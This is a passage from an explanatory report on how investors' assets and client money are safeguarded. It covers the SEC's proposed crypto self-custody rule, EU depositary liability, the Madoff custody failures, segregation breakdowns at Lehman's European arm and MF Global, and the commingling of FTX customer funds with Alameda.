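On October 1, 2026, the SEC proposed to go further and let advisers hold the keys to clients' cryptoassets themselves. Asset Servicing Times' *US SEC proposes amendments for custody of cryptoassets rules* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described this as a compliant route where none had existed. Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), a commentary by a bitcoin owner, lists the conditions. The adviser would have to determine in writing every quarter that no qualified custodian is available. Two people would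 have to authorize each transaction. The adviser would have to keep each client's coins at separate addresses on the blockchain, the public ledger of transactions, and an outside accountant would report on the adviser's controls.

Clients would also receive their addresses, so they could look up their balances without relying on the adviser. This is a rather good way to expose a false report, and in one respect better than a quarterly letter from a bank, because a client can check on any day. It does nothing to prevent theft, because both people who authorize a transfer work for the adviser.

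The SEC considered giving each client a share of the key, so that the adviser could not move the coins alone. It acknowledged that this would reduce the risk of unauthorized transfers. But clients might lose their shares and therefore their coins, and waiting for a client's approval could make a frequent trader miss opportunities. Bureaucracy Times objects that the delay hurts the adviser's strategy but doesn't endanger the client's coins. This objection is only partly fair, because clients pay for the strategy too.

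A more basic problem is that the adviser decides whether a qualified custodian is available, and therefore whether it may hold the coins itself. Three financial trade associations had already warned Atkins that self-custody would endanger clients' assets unless advisers had to follow the same safeguards as existing custodians, according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Press SEC on Crypto Custody Safeguards*.

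The SEC estimated that the whole proposal would cost about $4.06 billion over ten years, discounted at 3 percent a year, and that self-custody would cost each adviser that chooses it about $434,000 a year. Spread evenly, the total is roughly $480 million a year. Even if all of that went to self-custody, it would cover only about 1,100 advisers, so the SEC evidently expects fewer than that to choose it. The SEC valued the benefits at only $1.5 million over the same period, but said it could not quantify the main one, wider access to crypto through advisers and funds.

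The public can comment until December 7, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*. Until the SEC adopts a final rule, an adviser that is not a qualified custodian has no general permission to hold clients' crypto securities.

### Europe makes the custodian pay

The US rule regulates advisers and leaves the custodian's liability mostly to its contract with the client. European Union law places more duties on the custodian. Every investment fund sold to the public under the EU's common rules, called a UCITS fund, must appoint a depositary, usually a bank, to hold its assets. The fund's manager cannot be the depositary, but a company in the same group can be if it meets conditions on independence. The depositary also monitors the fund's cash and must refuse instructions that break the law or the fund's rules.

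If the depositary loses a share or bond that it holds in custody, it must return an identical one or its value without undue delay. It is excused only if it proves that an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss and that no reasonable effort could have avoided the consequences. The depositary remains liable even if it passes the asset to a sub-custodian. If an employee of the sub-custodian steals the shares, the depositary must replace them for the fund and recover the money from the sub-custodian. The rules for hedge funds and other alternative funds are similar, but they let the depositary transfer its liability to the sub-custodian by contract in limited circumstances.

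A simple calculation shows why this affects how carefully a custodian checks. Suppose a custodian places $100 million of a fund's shares with a sub-custodian, and there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that they will all disappear. Regular inspections would cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1 percent. The expected loss then falls by

(0.005 − 0.001) × $100 million = $400,000,

so the inspections are worth paying for. But the custodian compares the $200,000 with the part of the loss that it would bear itself. If s is that share, inspecting pays only when

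s × $400,000 > $200,000, or s > 0.5.

A custodian that expects to compensate the fund in only one case in five has s = 0.2. Inspections would save it $80,000 but cost $200,000. Under the European rule, s is close to 1, so the same custodian has good reason to inspect.

This is a simplification, because custodians also care about their reputation and their regulators, and a custodian liable only for negligence would still inspect if it expected a court to find it negligent for not inspecting. But the investor usually has to prove what the custodian failed to do, and the evidence is in the custodian's files. European law puts the burden of proof on the custodian when assets are lost.

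Strict liability has its own drawbacks. A depositary may charge higher fees or refuse to hold assets in countries where it doesn't trust the local sub-custodians, and it may be unable to cover a loss larger than its capital. The duty to restore lost assets also covers only those the depositary can hold. For a building or a stake in a private company, it only has to verify that the fund is the owner and keep a record, and it is liable only if it negligently or intentionally fails in its duties.

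## Madoff: an adviser that held its own clients' assets

Bernard Madoff's firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, chose investments for its advisory clients, executed the trades as broker and supposedly held the shares as custodian. Hedge funds normally divide these jobs among separate companies, but the US custody rule allowed one firm to do all three.

About 20 people in one office ran the advisory business under Madoff's control, according to the Privy Council's 2023 judgment in *Primeo Fund (in Official Liquidation) v Bank of Bermuda (Cayman) Ltd*. The same people produced the trade confirmations and the monthly statements, so a client who checked one against the other was only comparing Madoff's own records. The Cayman trial judge found that this single-source reporting was unique in the hedge fund industry.

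Madoff claimed to buy shares in large US companies along with options that limited both gains and losses, and to move the money into Treasury bills (short-term government debt) between rounds of trading. The firm did none of this for its advisory clients. But it also had a genuine business as a market maker, buying and selling shares with other brokers, so it had an account at the Depository Trust Company.

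Much of the clients' money came through feeder funds, which collect money from investors and place it with another manager. The largest was Fairfield Sentry. Others included Kingate, Primeo and Herald.

### The comparison with the depository

In 2009 the SEC Office of Inspector General hired consultants to work out what the agency's examiners would have found if they had asked for outside data. The consultants took the confirmations that Madoff's firm had sent to Fairfield Sentry in January 2005. These gave its holdings at the end of the month, so the consultants removed the last few days' trades to find what it supposedly owned on 26 January. For 14 large US companies, the total was 35,682,300 shares. The depository's record for the whole Madoff firm on that date was 90,200 shares of the same companies. The reconciliation difference was

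D = 35,682,300 − 90,200 = 35,592,100 shares.

The confirmations listed almost 400 times as many shares for Fairfield as the account held in total. Most of the account's 90,200 shares probably belonged to the market-making business, and the other feeder funds also had claims.

Trades took three business days to settle at the time, so recent purchases might not yet have reached the account. This would explain the difference only if Fairfield had bought nearly all of its 35.7 million shares in the previous three days.

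The consultants also compared trading volumes, because a broker's total trading in a share must be at least as large as its trading for any one client. Statements to Kingate's two funds showed purchases and sales of 1,643,600 Oracle shares on 14 March 2005. Madoff's firm had reported only about 136,850 to the Nasdaq trade-reporting system for all its Oracle trading that day, so it had supposedly traded about 12 times as much for one client as it reported for the whole firm.

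The discrepancy was largest for Oracle in a sample of 14 companies over four trading days. Kingate's figure was at least twice the firm's reported total for every company on every day. Records from the clearing house that settled brokers' trades gave a similar result.

### Trades in Europe and Treasury bills

Madoff explained the missing US trades by telling SEC examiners that he traded for institutional clients in Europe before the US market opened. The consultants found this implausible because the London exchange opened only four hours before the Nasdaq reporting system, and few people traded US shares there at that time. Madoff would have had to trade several hundred thousand shares of each company in those hours every day. Still, US records alone were not enough to rule it out, and shares bought abroad might have been with a foreign custodian.

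Treasury bills were harder to check. On some days Fairfield's entire portfolio was supposedly in Treasury bills, so an examiner who chose one of those days would have expected to find no Fairfield shares at the depository. Institutions in several countries, some outside the SEC's supervision, could hold the bills, and the consultants thought an examiner might have failed to establish the total.

*Trustee's Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), a court brief for Irving Picard, the trustee liquidating Madoff's firm, states that the accounts were supposedly always in cash or Treasury bills at the end of the year. An auditor who compared only year-end shareholdings with the depository's record would therefore have found nothing wrong.

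### How the SEC missed it

In December 2003, SEC examiners drafted a request for Madoff's trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers, which collected brokers' trade reports, but they never sent it. Another team examined the firm in 2005 and asked Barclays about Madoff's trading. Barclays answered that his firm had recently opened an account and that the account had no recent transactions. It also mentioned that the firm had a relationship with Barclays' British affiliate, which the examiners never contacted. Madoff gave the SEC his depository account number when he testified in 2006, but the agency did not use it.

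The examiners could also have asked the clients. Madoff told the 2005 team that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". Both teams had a list of clients but contacted none of them. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, one team believed it might face legal liability if it approached the feeder funds.

### Why the feeder funds did not verify the assets

Madoff insisted on performing all three functions, and the feeder funds accepted this as a condition of investing with him. They also hired reputable outside firms, which made the arrangement look more independent than it was.

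Primeo, a Cayman Islands fund managed by Bank Austria, is the best documented example. In December 1993 it appointed a Luxembourg company as its custodian. The company belonged to the Bank of Bermuda group, which HSBC bought in 2004, and the courts call it HSBC. In January 1994 Primeo also signed agreements that let Madoff's firm hold the assets the firm managed. The Cayman courts later decided that HSBC had no duty to safeguard those assets before August 2002, because Madoff's firm was their custodian. So for more than eight years Primeo had a bank as its custodian, but only Madoff's firm was responsible for safeguarding the assets Madoff managed.

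In August 2002 HSBC and Madoff's firm signed a sub-custody agreement that made HSBC responsible for the assets but left Madoff's firm holding them. The trial judge held that HSBC now had to satisfy itself that the firm was a suitable sub-custodian, and that HSBC was liable for losses caused by the firm's breaches of duty. This changed who might have to compensate Primeo, but Madoff still supplied all the information about the assets.

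By 2005 several firms were giving assurances about Primeo's Madoff investments:

| Firm | What it provided | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Bermuda, the administrator | The value of the fund | Madoff's records and the auditor's opinion |
| Ernst & Young, the auditor | An opinion on the fund's accounts | HSBC's confirmation of the assets |
| HSBC, the custodian | Confirmation of the assets | Madoff's records |

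All three of these checks depended on Madoff's office, though an investor might have thought they were separate. The administrator and the custodian were not separate from each other in practice, since the Bank of Bermuda had delegated most of its work to the same HSBC company.

By October 2002 senior managers in the Bank of Bermuda group had informally decided to ask KPMG, an accounting firm, for independent confirmation of the assets that Madoff held for Primeo and two other clients, but they never carried out the decision. In early 2005 Ernst & Young was no longer willing to rely on Madoff's own auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, and considered resigning unless it could audit Madoff's firm itself. It then accepted HSBC's written confirmation of the assets, though HSBC had copied the information from Madoff.

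The Bank of Bermuda argued that an administrator's reconciliation meant only checking that transactions matched holdings and invoices matched payments. By that standard, comparing one set of Madoff's records with another was enough. The Privy Council rejected the argument because the administrator had to satisfy itself that the assets existed, and it could not do so from a single source. The Privy Council upheld findings that the bank was negligent from 2002 and grossly negligent from spring 2005, when it knew that the auditor was relying on HSBC and that HSBC was relying on Madoff.

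The courts also blamed the fund, Primeo. The trial judge thought the risk must have been obvious to everyone involved, including Primeo's promoters and advisers, and would have cut any damages against the Bank of Bermuda by 75 percent for the fund's own negligence. The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal preferred a 50 percent reduction.

### KPMG's reports and the forged records

KPMG eventually reviewed Madoff's firm for HSBC. Its first report, in 2006, listed 25 risks, and its second, in 2008, listed 28. The reports contained no evidence of impropriety, but KPMG said it had relied on information from HSBC and Madoff's staff without independently verifying it. The Privy Council agreed with the lower courts that the reports gave the Bank of Bermuda no good reason to continue as before.

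HSBC could have made use of the list of risks by asking for the depository's record or advising its clients to leave. A second report based on much the same information could describe the weaknesses in more detail, but it could not show whether Madoff had the shares.

Madoff's staff forged depository reports and showed them to an accounting firm, so asking Madoff for the depository's record would not have been enough. Direct confirmation from the depository would have exposed the forgery.

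Jeffrey Tucker, a founder of the group that ran Fairfield Sentry, later testified that Madoff had shown him proof of the fund's holdings on a visit in May 2001. Tucker said he looked at what he was told was a depository screen and matched one holding with trades he remembered from about six months before. He had never seen such a screen before and took no printout. The Madoff Trustee argues that the visit probably never happened, noting that neither the building's records nor Madoff's calendar had an entry for it. Even if Tucker's account is accurate, Madoff chose what he saw, and matching one holding would have confirmed little about a portfolio of billions of dollars.

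### Citco as custodian in name only

The Trustee similarly alleges that Fairfield Sentry's custodian, the financial services group Citco, was "custodian in name only". According to him, Citco held assets for other Fairfield funds in the ordinary way, but for Sentry it copied Madoff's figures into its own records without checking them.

According to the brief, Fairfield wanted Citco's name partly so that it could list the fund on the Irish Stock Exchange, which required a custodian separate from the investment adviser. The fund's offering documents did not mention Citco's limited role until 2006, when Citco insisted that Fairfield disclose it and also tried to resign as custodian. Fairfield offered a large fee increase, and Citco stayed.

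The brief portrays Citco's staff as worried. An internal auditor questioned for years whether Madoff had the assets and whether they even existed. Citco sent people to Madoff's office in 2002 and reported internally that the mission had "failed". It tried again for more than ten months in 2008, but Fairfield ignored several of its messages. These doubts do not fully excuse Citco, because it could still have refused to act as custodian.

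Fairfield also employed a consultant, Gil Berman, who summarized Madoff's monthly statements. The Trustee alleges that Fairfield told an investor that Berman independently verified the trading, although it had instructed him only to report the activity. In 2008 Berman noticed options trades that did not fit the strategy and suggested an audit of the assets. Fairfield did not arrange one, according to the brief.

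These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit against Fairfield's companies, founders and executives. The defendants deny knowing that Madoff was a fraud. They say they relied on his reputation, and their expert argues that investing their own money in a scheme they knew was fake would have been irrational. The Trustee's lawyers quote these arguments mainly to attack them, so the brief is a poor basis for judging the defense.

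The dispute over what Fairfield knew is also separate from whether Citco did a custodian's job. A court could accept that Citco merely copied Madoff's figures and still find that Fairfield's executives believed the figures were real.

### Could the funds have obtained an outside record?

The SEC Office of Inspector General's review suggests that the feeder funds could not have repeated its trading analysis. Only the SEC, the industry regulator, Nasdaq and the clearing organizations could see the trades that Madoff's firm had reported and cleared. The funds, their advisers and their auditors had no access to them without special legal authority.

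In Primeo's case in 2017, the Cayman trial judge took a different approach and found that a separate account at the depository for clients' shares, or notices sent directly to HSBC, would have provided independent confirmation of the assets.

These findings are compatible. Primeo had no right to inspect Madoff's existing account or his trading records, which included business for other people. But Primeo and HSBC could have made an outside record a condition of investing. A separate account would have helped by keeping clients' shares apart from the market maker's, though HSBC would still have needed direct confirmation of the balance.

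Madoff would probably have refused, because agreeing would have exposed him. His refusal would have been a warning, but it would have protected Primeo only if the fund had then withdrawn its money.

The trial judge was not persuaded that it would have done so in 2002, 2005 or 2007. He thought Primeo's directors would have continued to invest with Madoff anyway, for example through other feeder funds. He found that HSBC and the Bank of Bermuda had breached their duties but dismissed the claims, partly for this reason.

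In 2019 the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge about 2002 but overturned his findings for 2005 and 2007. It held that if Ernst & Young had declined to give a clean opinion, Primeo would probably have withdrawn its money and not put it back through another feeder fund. The remaining uncertainty was the chance that the auditor would have declined without HSBC's confirmations. HSBC challenged this ruling before the Privy Council, partly because Primeo had not argued loss of a chance at trial.

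The Court of Appeal's view seems more plausible for 2005 than the trial judge's. Directors who tolerate an unusual arrangement that their auditor has approved are less likely to stay once the auditor refuses to approve it. But the trial judge had a point about incentives. Madoff reported steady returns and had always paid clients who asked for their money back, so a fund that left would have given up what looked like a profitable investment because of a suspicion. The depository's figure of 90,200 shares would have been much harder to ignore than a suspicion.

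### What a custodian owes when the assets never existed

Madoff's repayments also made it harder to determine what HSBC owed. Between August 2002 and May 2007, Primeo withdrew $25.25 million more from Madoff's firm than it paid in. HSBC argued that Primeo had therefore suffered no net loss in the period for which HSBC was responsible.

The Privy Council held that Primeo lost money each time it sent cash to Madoff, because he immediately misused it. If the fund sent him $10 million and later received $4 million attributable to that investment, it lost $10 million when he stole the money, and the later payment reduced the damages to $6 million. The court accepted HSBC's argument that repayments counted but rejected its claim that there was no loss until the scheme collapsed.

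In May 2007 Primeo exchanged its direct Madoff investments for shares in Herald, another feeder fund that used HSBC as custodian. From then on, HSBC's duty as Primeo's custodian covered only the Herald shares, which it kept safe. Primeo did own those shares, but their reported value depended on assets that Herald had supposedly placed with Madoff.

Herald sued HSBC in Luxembourg in 2009 for the return of its securities and cash. A district court dismissed the securities claim in 2013. But lower courts later found that HSBC had been negligent in authorizing Madoff's firm to invest for Herald despite serious doubts within the bank, according to American Banker's *Madoff Ponzi scheme haunts HSBC, which faces $1 billion hit*.

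On 24 October 2025, Luxembourg's Court of Cassation rejected HSBC's appeal over the securities but accepted its appeal over the cash, according to the bank's *Update on Herald Fund SPC litigation relating to the Madoff fraud* (2025). The cash claim was for about $500 million, and American Banker reported that the court decided it on a legal technicality.

HSBC set aside $1.1 billion for the case, an accounting estimate rather than an award of damages. Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Takes $1.1 Billion Hit on Madoff Fraud Litigation* (2025) put the effect on the bank's main capital ratio at about 0.15 percentage points. Herald was seeking $2.5 billion in securities and cash, or $5.6 billion in damages, plus interest on either, according to Finance Magnates' *Bernie Madoff Case Comes Back to Haunt HSBC With $1.1B Hit*.

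A custodian that is liable for lost assets has less reason to check its sub-custodian if it can expect to spend many years disputing what it owes. Almost 17 years after Madoff's arrest, HSBC was still preparing a second appeal to the Luxembourg Court of Appeal.

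## Keeping client money apart: Lehman Brothers International Europe and MF Global

An investor can leave shares with an independent custodian for years, but a broker needs its clients' cash every day to pay for trades and provide margin. Regulators therefore usually let the broker control the cash but require client money segregation: the broker must keep clients' money in accounts legally and practically separate from its own. If the broker fails, its creditors should have no claim on that money.

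### How segregation works

British investment firms hold client money on trust. The firm has legal title and can operate the account, but the money belongs to the clients. The Court of Appeal explains the rules, set out in chapter 7 of the regulator's Client Assets Sourcebook (CASS 7), in *Lehman Bros. Int. (Europe) (In Administration) v CRC Credit Fund Ltd* (2010). The firm opens accounts identified as client accounts and tells the bank that it holds the money as trustee. After that notice, the bank cannot use the money to pay off the firm's overdraft. But the bank still follows the firm's instructions, so the notice does not stop the firm from making an improper withdrawal.

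US futures brokers must also keep customers' money separate, under a statute that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. The CFTC (2025) explains that a broker may not use one customer's money to support another's trades.

Every business day the firm calculates how much it should be holding. Write eᵢ for what it owes client i, B for the balance in the client bank accounts, and T for the clients' money at clearing houses and other brokers. The requirement Q, the resource M and the shortfall S are

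Q = Σ max(eᵢ, 0), M = B + T, S = Q − M.

If S is positive, the firm pays that amount into the client accounts from its own money. If S is negative, the firm may withdraw the excess.

For a client who trades futures, eᵢ is roughly what the firm would owe the client if it closed all their positions at that day's prices. The High Court of Justice's *Statement of Assumed Facts* (2009) gives the example of a client, A, who deposits $1 million, gains $100,000 on one position and pays in another $150,000 to open a new one. The firm then owes A $1.25 million, including the money A has put up as margin.

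Suppose the firm also owes client B $800,000, while client C has lost more than he deposited and owes the firm $150,000. There is $1.4 million in the client bank accounts and $500,000 at the clearing house. Then

Q = $1,250,000 + $800,000 + 0 = $2,050,000,

M = $1,400,000 + $500,000 = $1,900,000,

S = $150,000.

The firm has to pay in $150,000. If it subtracted C's debt from what it owed the others, the requirement would fall to $1.9 million and the shortfall would disappear, but A and B would in effect be lending C the money.

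Firms have little time to pay in a shortfall. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), now the British regulator, gives a simple version of the rule in *CASS 13.10 Records, accounts and reconciliations*, which covers firms that manage compensation claims. They must identify the reason for a shortfall and make it up by the end of the business day after they discover it.

The bank and the clearing house can confirm the $1.9 million, but the $2.05 million comes from the firm's own books. If the firm leaves B out of the calculation, Q falls to $1.25 million. It can then withdraw $650,000 and still show no shortfall.

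### Lehman's daily payment

Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE, was the main European trading company of the US investment bank Lehman Brothers. It entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, at 7:56 a.m. on Monday, 15 September 2008. The administrators and other parties to the later litigation agreed a set of facts for the court to assume, so some of the figures are provisional.

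Under CASS 7's "normal approach", a firm pays client money directly into a client account by the next business day. LBIE used the "alternative approach", which was open only to firms whose auditors were satisfied with their systems. Clients' money first went into LBIE's own accounts. Each morning LBIE calculated what it had owed clients at the previous day's close, then made a single payment into or out of the client accounts. This was convenient for a firm that regularly handled more than 50 currencies for over 1,500 clients.

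It also exposed the money to LBIE's parent company overnight. Lehman managed cash centrally and regularly moved client money from LBIE's accounts to the parent's each evening, and LBIE segregated an equal amount the next morning. LBIE already owed its parent money, so these transfers reduced that debt rather than giving LBIE a claim on the parent.

LBIE made its last daily payment on the morning of Friday, 12 September, using Thursday's figures. It never segregated the client money that arrived after Thursday's close. But for some clients, Thursday's figures were too high. Futures clients withdrew about $274 million on Friday, so on Monday LBIE would have reduced the amount it segregated for futures and options from just under $1.2 billion to just over $0.9 billion.

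LBIE kept a buffer of $104.8 million for recent receipts it had not yet identified. It set this amount once a year by averaging five sample days, using a formula agreed with the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator. The buffer could cover ordinary delays in sorting payments but was far too small to cover clients whom LBIE had wrongly left out of the calculation.

The largest sum LBIE failed to segregate was money it held for other Lehman companies. Those companies claimed more than $3 billion, while the main client accounts held only $1.9 billion. LBIE believed it did not have to segregate this money, and its parent contended that the FSA had supported the approach. By the time of the appeal, all sides agreed that LBIE should have segregated client money even when the client was an affiliate. LBIE had also segregated nothing for CRC Credit Fund, an outside client, though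 it should have set aside at least $76 million.

LBIE did segregate $1.9 billion, but it had deposited $1 billion of that with Lehman Brothers Bankhaus, a German bank in the same group. The German regulator froze the bank on the day LBIE entered administration, and insolvency proceedings followed in November. Segregation protects clients from the firm's creditors, but not from the failure of the bank that holds their money.

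### Who shares the loss

CASS 7 requires the administrators of a failed firm to pool client money and divide it in proportion to what each client is owed. The rules were unclear about money that the firm should have segregated but had not. The courts had to decide when the trust arose, which money belonged in the pool and who could share in it.

| Question | High Court, 2009 | Court of Appeal, 2010 | Supreme Court majority, 2012 |
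|---|---|---|---|
| When does the trust arise? | When the firm receives the money | When the firm receives the money | When the firm receives the money |
| Which money belongs in the pool? | Only money in segregated accounts | All identifiable client money | All identifiable client money |
| Who shares in the pool? | Clients whose money the firm segregated | All clients entitled to segregation | All clients entitled to segregation |

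All five judges agreed about the trust in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (In Administration)* (2012). They thought it would be unnatural for money to stop belonging to the client when it reached the firm and become the client's again when the firm segregated it. Lords Hope and Walker dissented on the other two questions.

A great deal of money depended on those questions. Suppose a failed firm owes client X $60 million, all of it segregated, and client Y $40 million, none of it segregated. Under the High Court's approach, X receives $60 million and Y has to search for his money in the firm's own accounts. Under the majority's approach, they share the pool 60 to 40, so X receives $36 million and Y $24 million if the administrators find no other client money. If the administrators trace $20 million in the firm's accounts, the pool grows to $80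 million, and X receives $48 million and Y $32 million.

The majority found the wording of CASS 7 inconclusive and chose the reading that gave clients as a whole more protection. They thought it arbitrary for a client's protection to depend on whether the firm had done its job. The Court of Appeal had similarly said that, under the High Court's ruling, weak controls at a firm could leave some clients with no claim of any substance.

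Mr Justice Briggs, who decided the case in the High Court, had wanted clients to get their money back quickly, and identifying client money in mixed accounts is slow. Lord Walker objected that clients with segregated money would have to compensate others they had not known about. The UKSC Blog's *Case comment in the matter of Lehman Brothers International Europe in administration* quotes his view that this made investment banking "more of a lottery than even its fiercest critics have supposed".

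The majority's answer seems fairer, because X had no more control than Y over what LBIE did each morning. But it means that even a client whose money the firm has segregated correctly depends on how the firm treats its other clients. Each client also had to prove a contractual right to segregation. Some of LBIE's contracts transferred ownership of the client's cash to LBIE, which generally did not segregate those clients' money.

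### Nearly ten years to repay the clients

Briggs was right about the delay, as the administrators were still working out who had a claim in September 2012, four years after the collapse. PwC's *Joint Administrators' eighth progress report* (2012) estimated that about 1,200 of LBIE's 6,200 trading counterparties were entitled to client money. The pool held about £0.7 billion, and the administrators had identified another £1.6 billion in LBIE's own estate that might belong to clients.

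According to *LBIE Final Report October 2025* (Grant, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), the administrators then paid 23.2 percent to 34 clients in April 2013, 25 percent in June 2014 and 51.8 percent in August 2018, for a total of 100 percent, plus interest. They had paid 229 clients with small claims in full much earlier, under an offer made in 2010. The litigation with Bankhaus began in 2009 and ended in a settlement in March 2014.

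By the end of April 2014, LBIE's administrators had paid ordinary creditors 100 percent of their admitted claims, while most clients waiting on the client money pool had received at most 23.2 percent. LBIE turned out to have more than enough assets to pay everyone, so the clients did not need the priority that the trust gave them, and the dispute over the trust delayed their money. By September 2013, 765 counterparties had chosen to leave the pool, giving up client money claims of about $3.38 billion in exchange for ordinary claims. This worked out well, but it would have been dangerous in 2008, when nobody could know that LBIE would have a surplus.

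### MF Global's last week

MF Global, a US futures broker, filed for bankruptcy on 31 October 2011. Unlike LBIE, it had withdrawn client money that it had already segregated.

Some withdrawals from those accounts were legal. A US broker may keep some of its own money in the customer accounts as a cushion and take out the excess. According to NDTV's *What led to MF Global downfall*, the broker must make sure there is a surplus before it uses the money for its own business. The daily calculation determined how much MF Global could withdraw, so an error could lead the firm to spend customers' money.

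In autumn 2011, MF Global ran short of cash as its trading partners closed their positions with it. Edith O'Brien, the assistant treasurer, complained in an email that she spent hours every day "shuffling cash and loans from entity to entity". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform*, James Giddens, the trustee who liquidated the broker, found that it had wired customers' money to banks and trading partners to cover overdrafts and demands for collateral.

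Christine Serwinski, the broker's North American finance chief, had questioned using client assets as working capital for the firm's securities business, according to the finance magazine CFO. She later testified that she knew little about how customers' money could have been misused in the final days. She could have objected to the general practice without knowing about each transfer.

Giddens dated the start of the shortfall to Wednesday, 26 October, in SIPC's *Status Update From The Office Of James W. Giddens* (2012). RCM Alternatives' *Damning Evidence in the MF Global Case*, a broker's summary of his later report, compares what the firm told regulators with what it actually held. For 26 October MF Global reported an excess of $633 million, but the accounts were $341 million short. The report was wrong by

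$633 million − (−$341 million) = $974 million.

On 27 October the actual shortfall was more than $413 million. The firm's figures still showed an excess because somebody had made a manual adjustment of $540 million and the calculation left out $200 million of outgoing wires. MF Global eventually reported a shortfall of $891,465,650 as of the close on Friday, 28 October, according to Fulcrum (2012).

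The calculation failed to reveal the problem in time because MF Global prepared it from its own records, which omitted some payments and which staff could adjust by hand. In a statement on PR Newswire (2012), Giddens also blamed management for expanding the business without building up the treasury staff and technology needed to manage its cash. The available evidence does not establish how much of the false surplus was deliberate rather than the result of confusion.

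### What the customers recovered

The total shortfall was about $1.6 billion, with about $900 million related to US accounts and $700 million to customers' trading on foreign exchanges. Much of the foreign part depended on a dispute like Lehman's. Giddens (2012) described to the Senate litigation with the administrators of MF Global's British affiliate over whether the affiliate had segregated about $700 million, or should have under English law.

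By June 2013 Giddens had returned 89 percent of US futures customers' money, and in 2014 he paid customers the rest. Louis Freeh, the trustee for MF Global's parent company, had suggested that the shortfall might be as small as $6 million, or that there might be a surplus of $120 million. A lawyer for customers put the shortfall in the hundreds of millions, according to The Forward's *Jon Corzine Slammed in Report on Collapse of MF Global*. Even if Freeh was right, customers had gone without money that should have been available to them on the day the broker failed.

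### What an outside record could have caught

LBIE and MF Global each did their own calculation and could move the money without anyone else's approval. LBIE's main error was understating what it owed clients, while MF Global overstated what it held because it left out $200 million of wires.

A regulator who compared MF Global's figures with its banks' records could have noticed the missing wires. US regulators later gained a direct view of brokers' bank balances. The same comparison at LBIE would have revealed much less, because the balances could match the calculation exactly while the calculation left out billions of dollars owed to affiliates. Somebody had to examine the list of clients and their contracts to find that error.

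Asking clients to confirm their balances, as accountants do under the US custody rule, might not have been enough either. An affiliate could have correctly confirmed that LBIE owed it $100 million, but that would not have settled whether LBIE had to segregate the money. The regulator or an auditor had to decide that, preferably before the firm failed.

### The rules in 2026

In Britain, a firm may now keep no more than 20 percent of its client money with banks in its own group. LBIE had deposited $1 billion of its $1.9 billion in client money with Bankhaus; under this cap, it could have deposited only about $380 million. The cap limits the damage from a group failure but doesn't eliminate it.

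The alternative approach survived, but a firm that uses it must now keep a buffer of its own money in the client accounts to cover the delay before segregation. CMS Law-Now's *The Supreme Court Ruling on client money* (2012) had predicted a change like this. The buffer protects money that arrives just before a failure, as it did at LBIE on the Friday, but only if the firm estimates the amount correctly.

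Under CASS 7, firms must also record the date and outcome of each reconciliation, including the requirement and the resource. The FCA says a firm should be able to work out within two business days how much it should hold for each client, which took LBIE's administrators years. On 7 May 2026 the FCA extended similar controls to payment and electronic money firms. These controls include daily reconciliation, monthly returns, an annual audit and a file of key records that the firm can retrieve within 48 hours, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *PS25/12 and CASS 15*.

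In 2013, the US CFTC adopted customer protection rules that require brokers to separate risk management from the trading business. Brokers must also notify regulators if segregated funds are insufficient or the firm's own cushion falls below its target.

The size of that cushion was more controversial. If the clearing house collects $300,000 of margin for a customer who has only $220,000 in his account, the missing $80,000 must come from the broker or from other customers. The broker therefore has to keep enough of its own money in the customer accounts to cover all such gaps. Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, dissented because the new deadline would make customers pay sooner and might nearly double the amount they had to provide in advance, according to Markets Media's *Derivatives industry vexed FCM rule*.

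He identifies a real drawback, but a later deadline exposes customers to one another's losses for longer. For now, the CFTC has compromised on a transitional deadline of 6 p.m. Eastern time. In 2015 it removed the automatic end date for that deadline, which now stays in place unless the agency changes it (CFTC 2015). In January 2025 the CFTC restated the underlying requirement in a rule about brokers that treat one customer's accounts separately when they calculate margin. The requirement still applies in 2026, and the broker still does the calculation.

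## FTX's commingled funds and cryptographic proof of reserves

LBIE and MF Global both had client accounts, but neither kept enough money in them. FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, took many customers' dollars through the bank accounts of Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded Alameda in 2017, two years before FTX. He owned about 90 percent of Alameda and 75 percent of the company behind the main exchange, FTX.com, according to Ray (2022), *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*. Alameda was also FTX's largest customer and its main market maker.

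### How customers' money reached Alameda

After the bankruptcy, FTX's new managers traced customers' deposits to accounts belonging to Alameda, North Dimension and FTX Digital Markets, according to the crypto news site Unchained. FTX had created North Dimension and falsely presented it as a trading firm. ForkLog reported that when a bank asked questions, a senior executive instructed an Alameda employee to lie, and the bank was told that customers "sometimes confuse FTX and Alameda". A bank asked to confirm Alameda's balance would therefore have given an accurate figure, but one that misleadingly included customers' deposits as Alameda's own money.

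Suppose a customer wires $1,000 to one of these accounts. FTX credits her with $1,000 on its website, and its internal ledger records that Alameda owes FTX the same amount:

customer +$1,000, Alameda −$1,000.

The entries balance. If Alameda then spends the $1,000 on a house, neither entry changes and the customer still sees $1,000 on her screen.

FTX kept this debt in an internal account and in 2022 began trying to separate out Alameda's part, according to a complaint described in The Block's *FTX used 'weird Korean account' to mask Alameda liabilities, CFTC says* (2022). Alameda's negative balance ended up in an account under a Korean customer's name, with no label linking it to Alameda. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that the purpose was to stop the balance from counting toward the interest Alameda paid on its credit line, according to newsletter writer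 Molly White.

An ordinary customer could not have run up such a debt. According to Judge Parker's appeal judgment in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), Wang told the jury that he and Bankman-Fried wrote "special privileges" for Alameda into FTX's code. One setting, which the CFTC calls the "allow negative flag", let Alameda make transactions without the funds to cover them. FTX also secretly exempted Alameda from parts of the system that automatically closed losing customers' positions.

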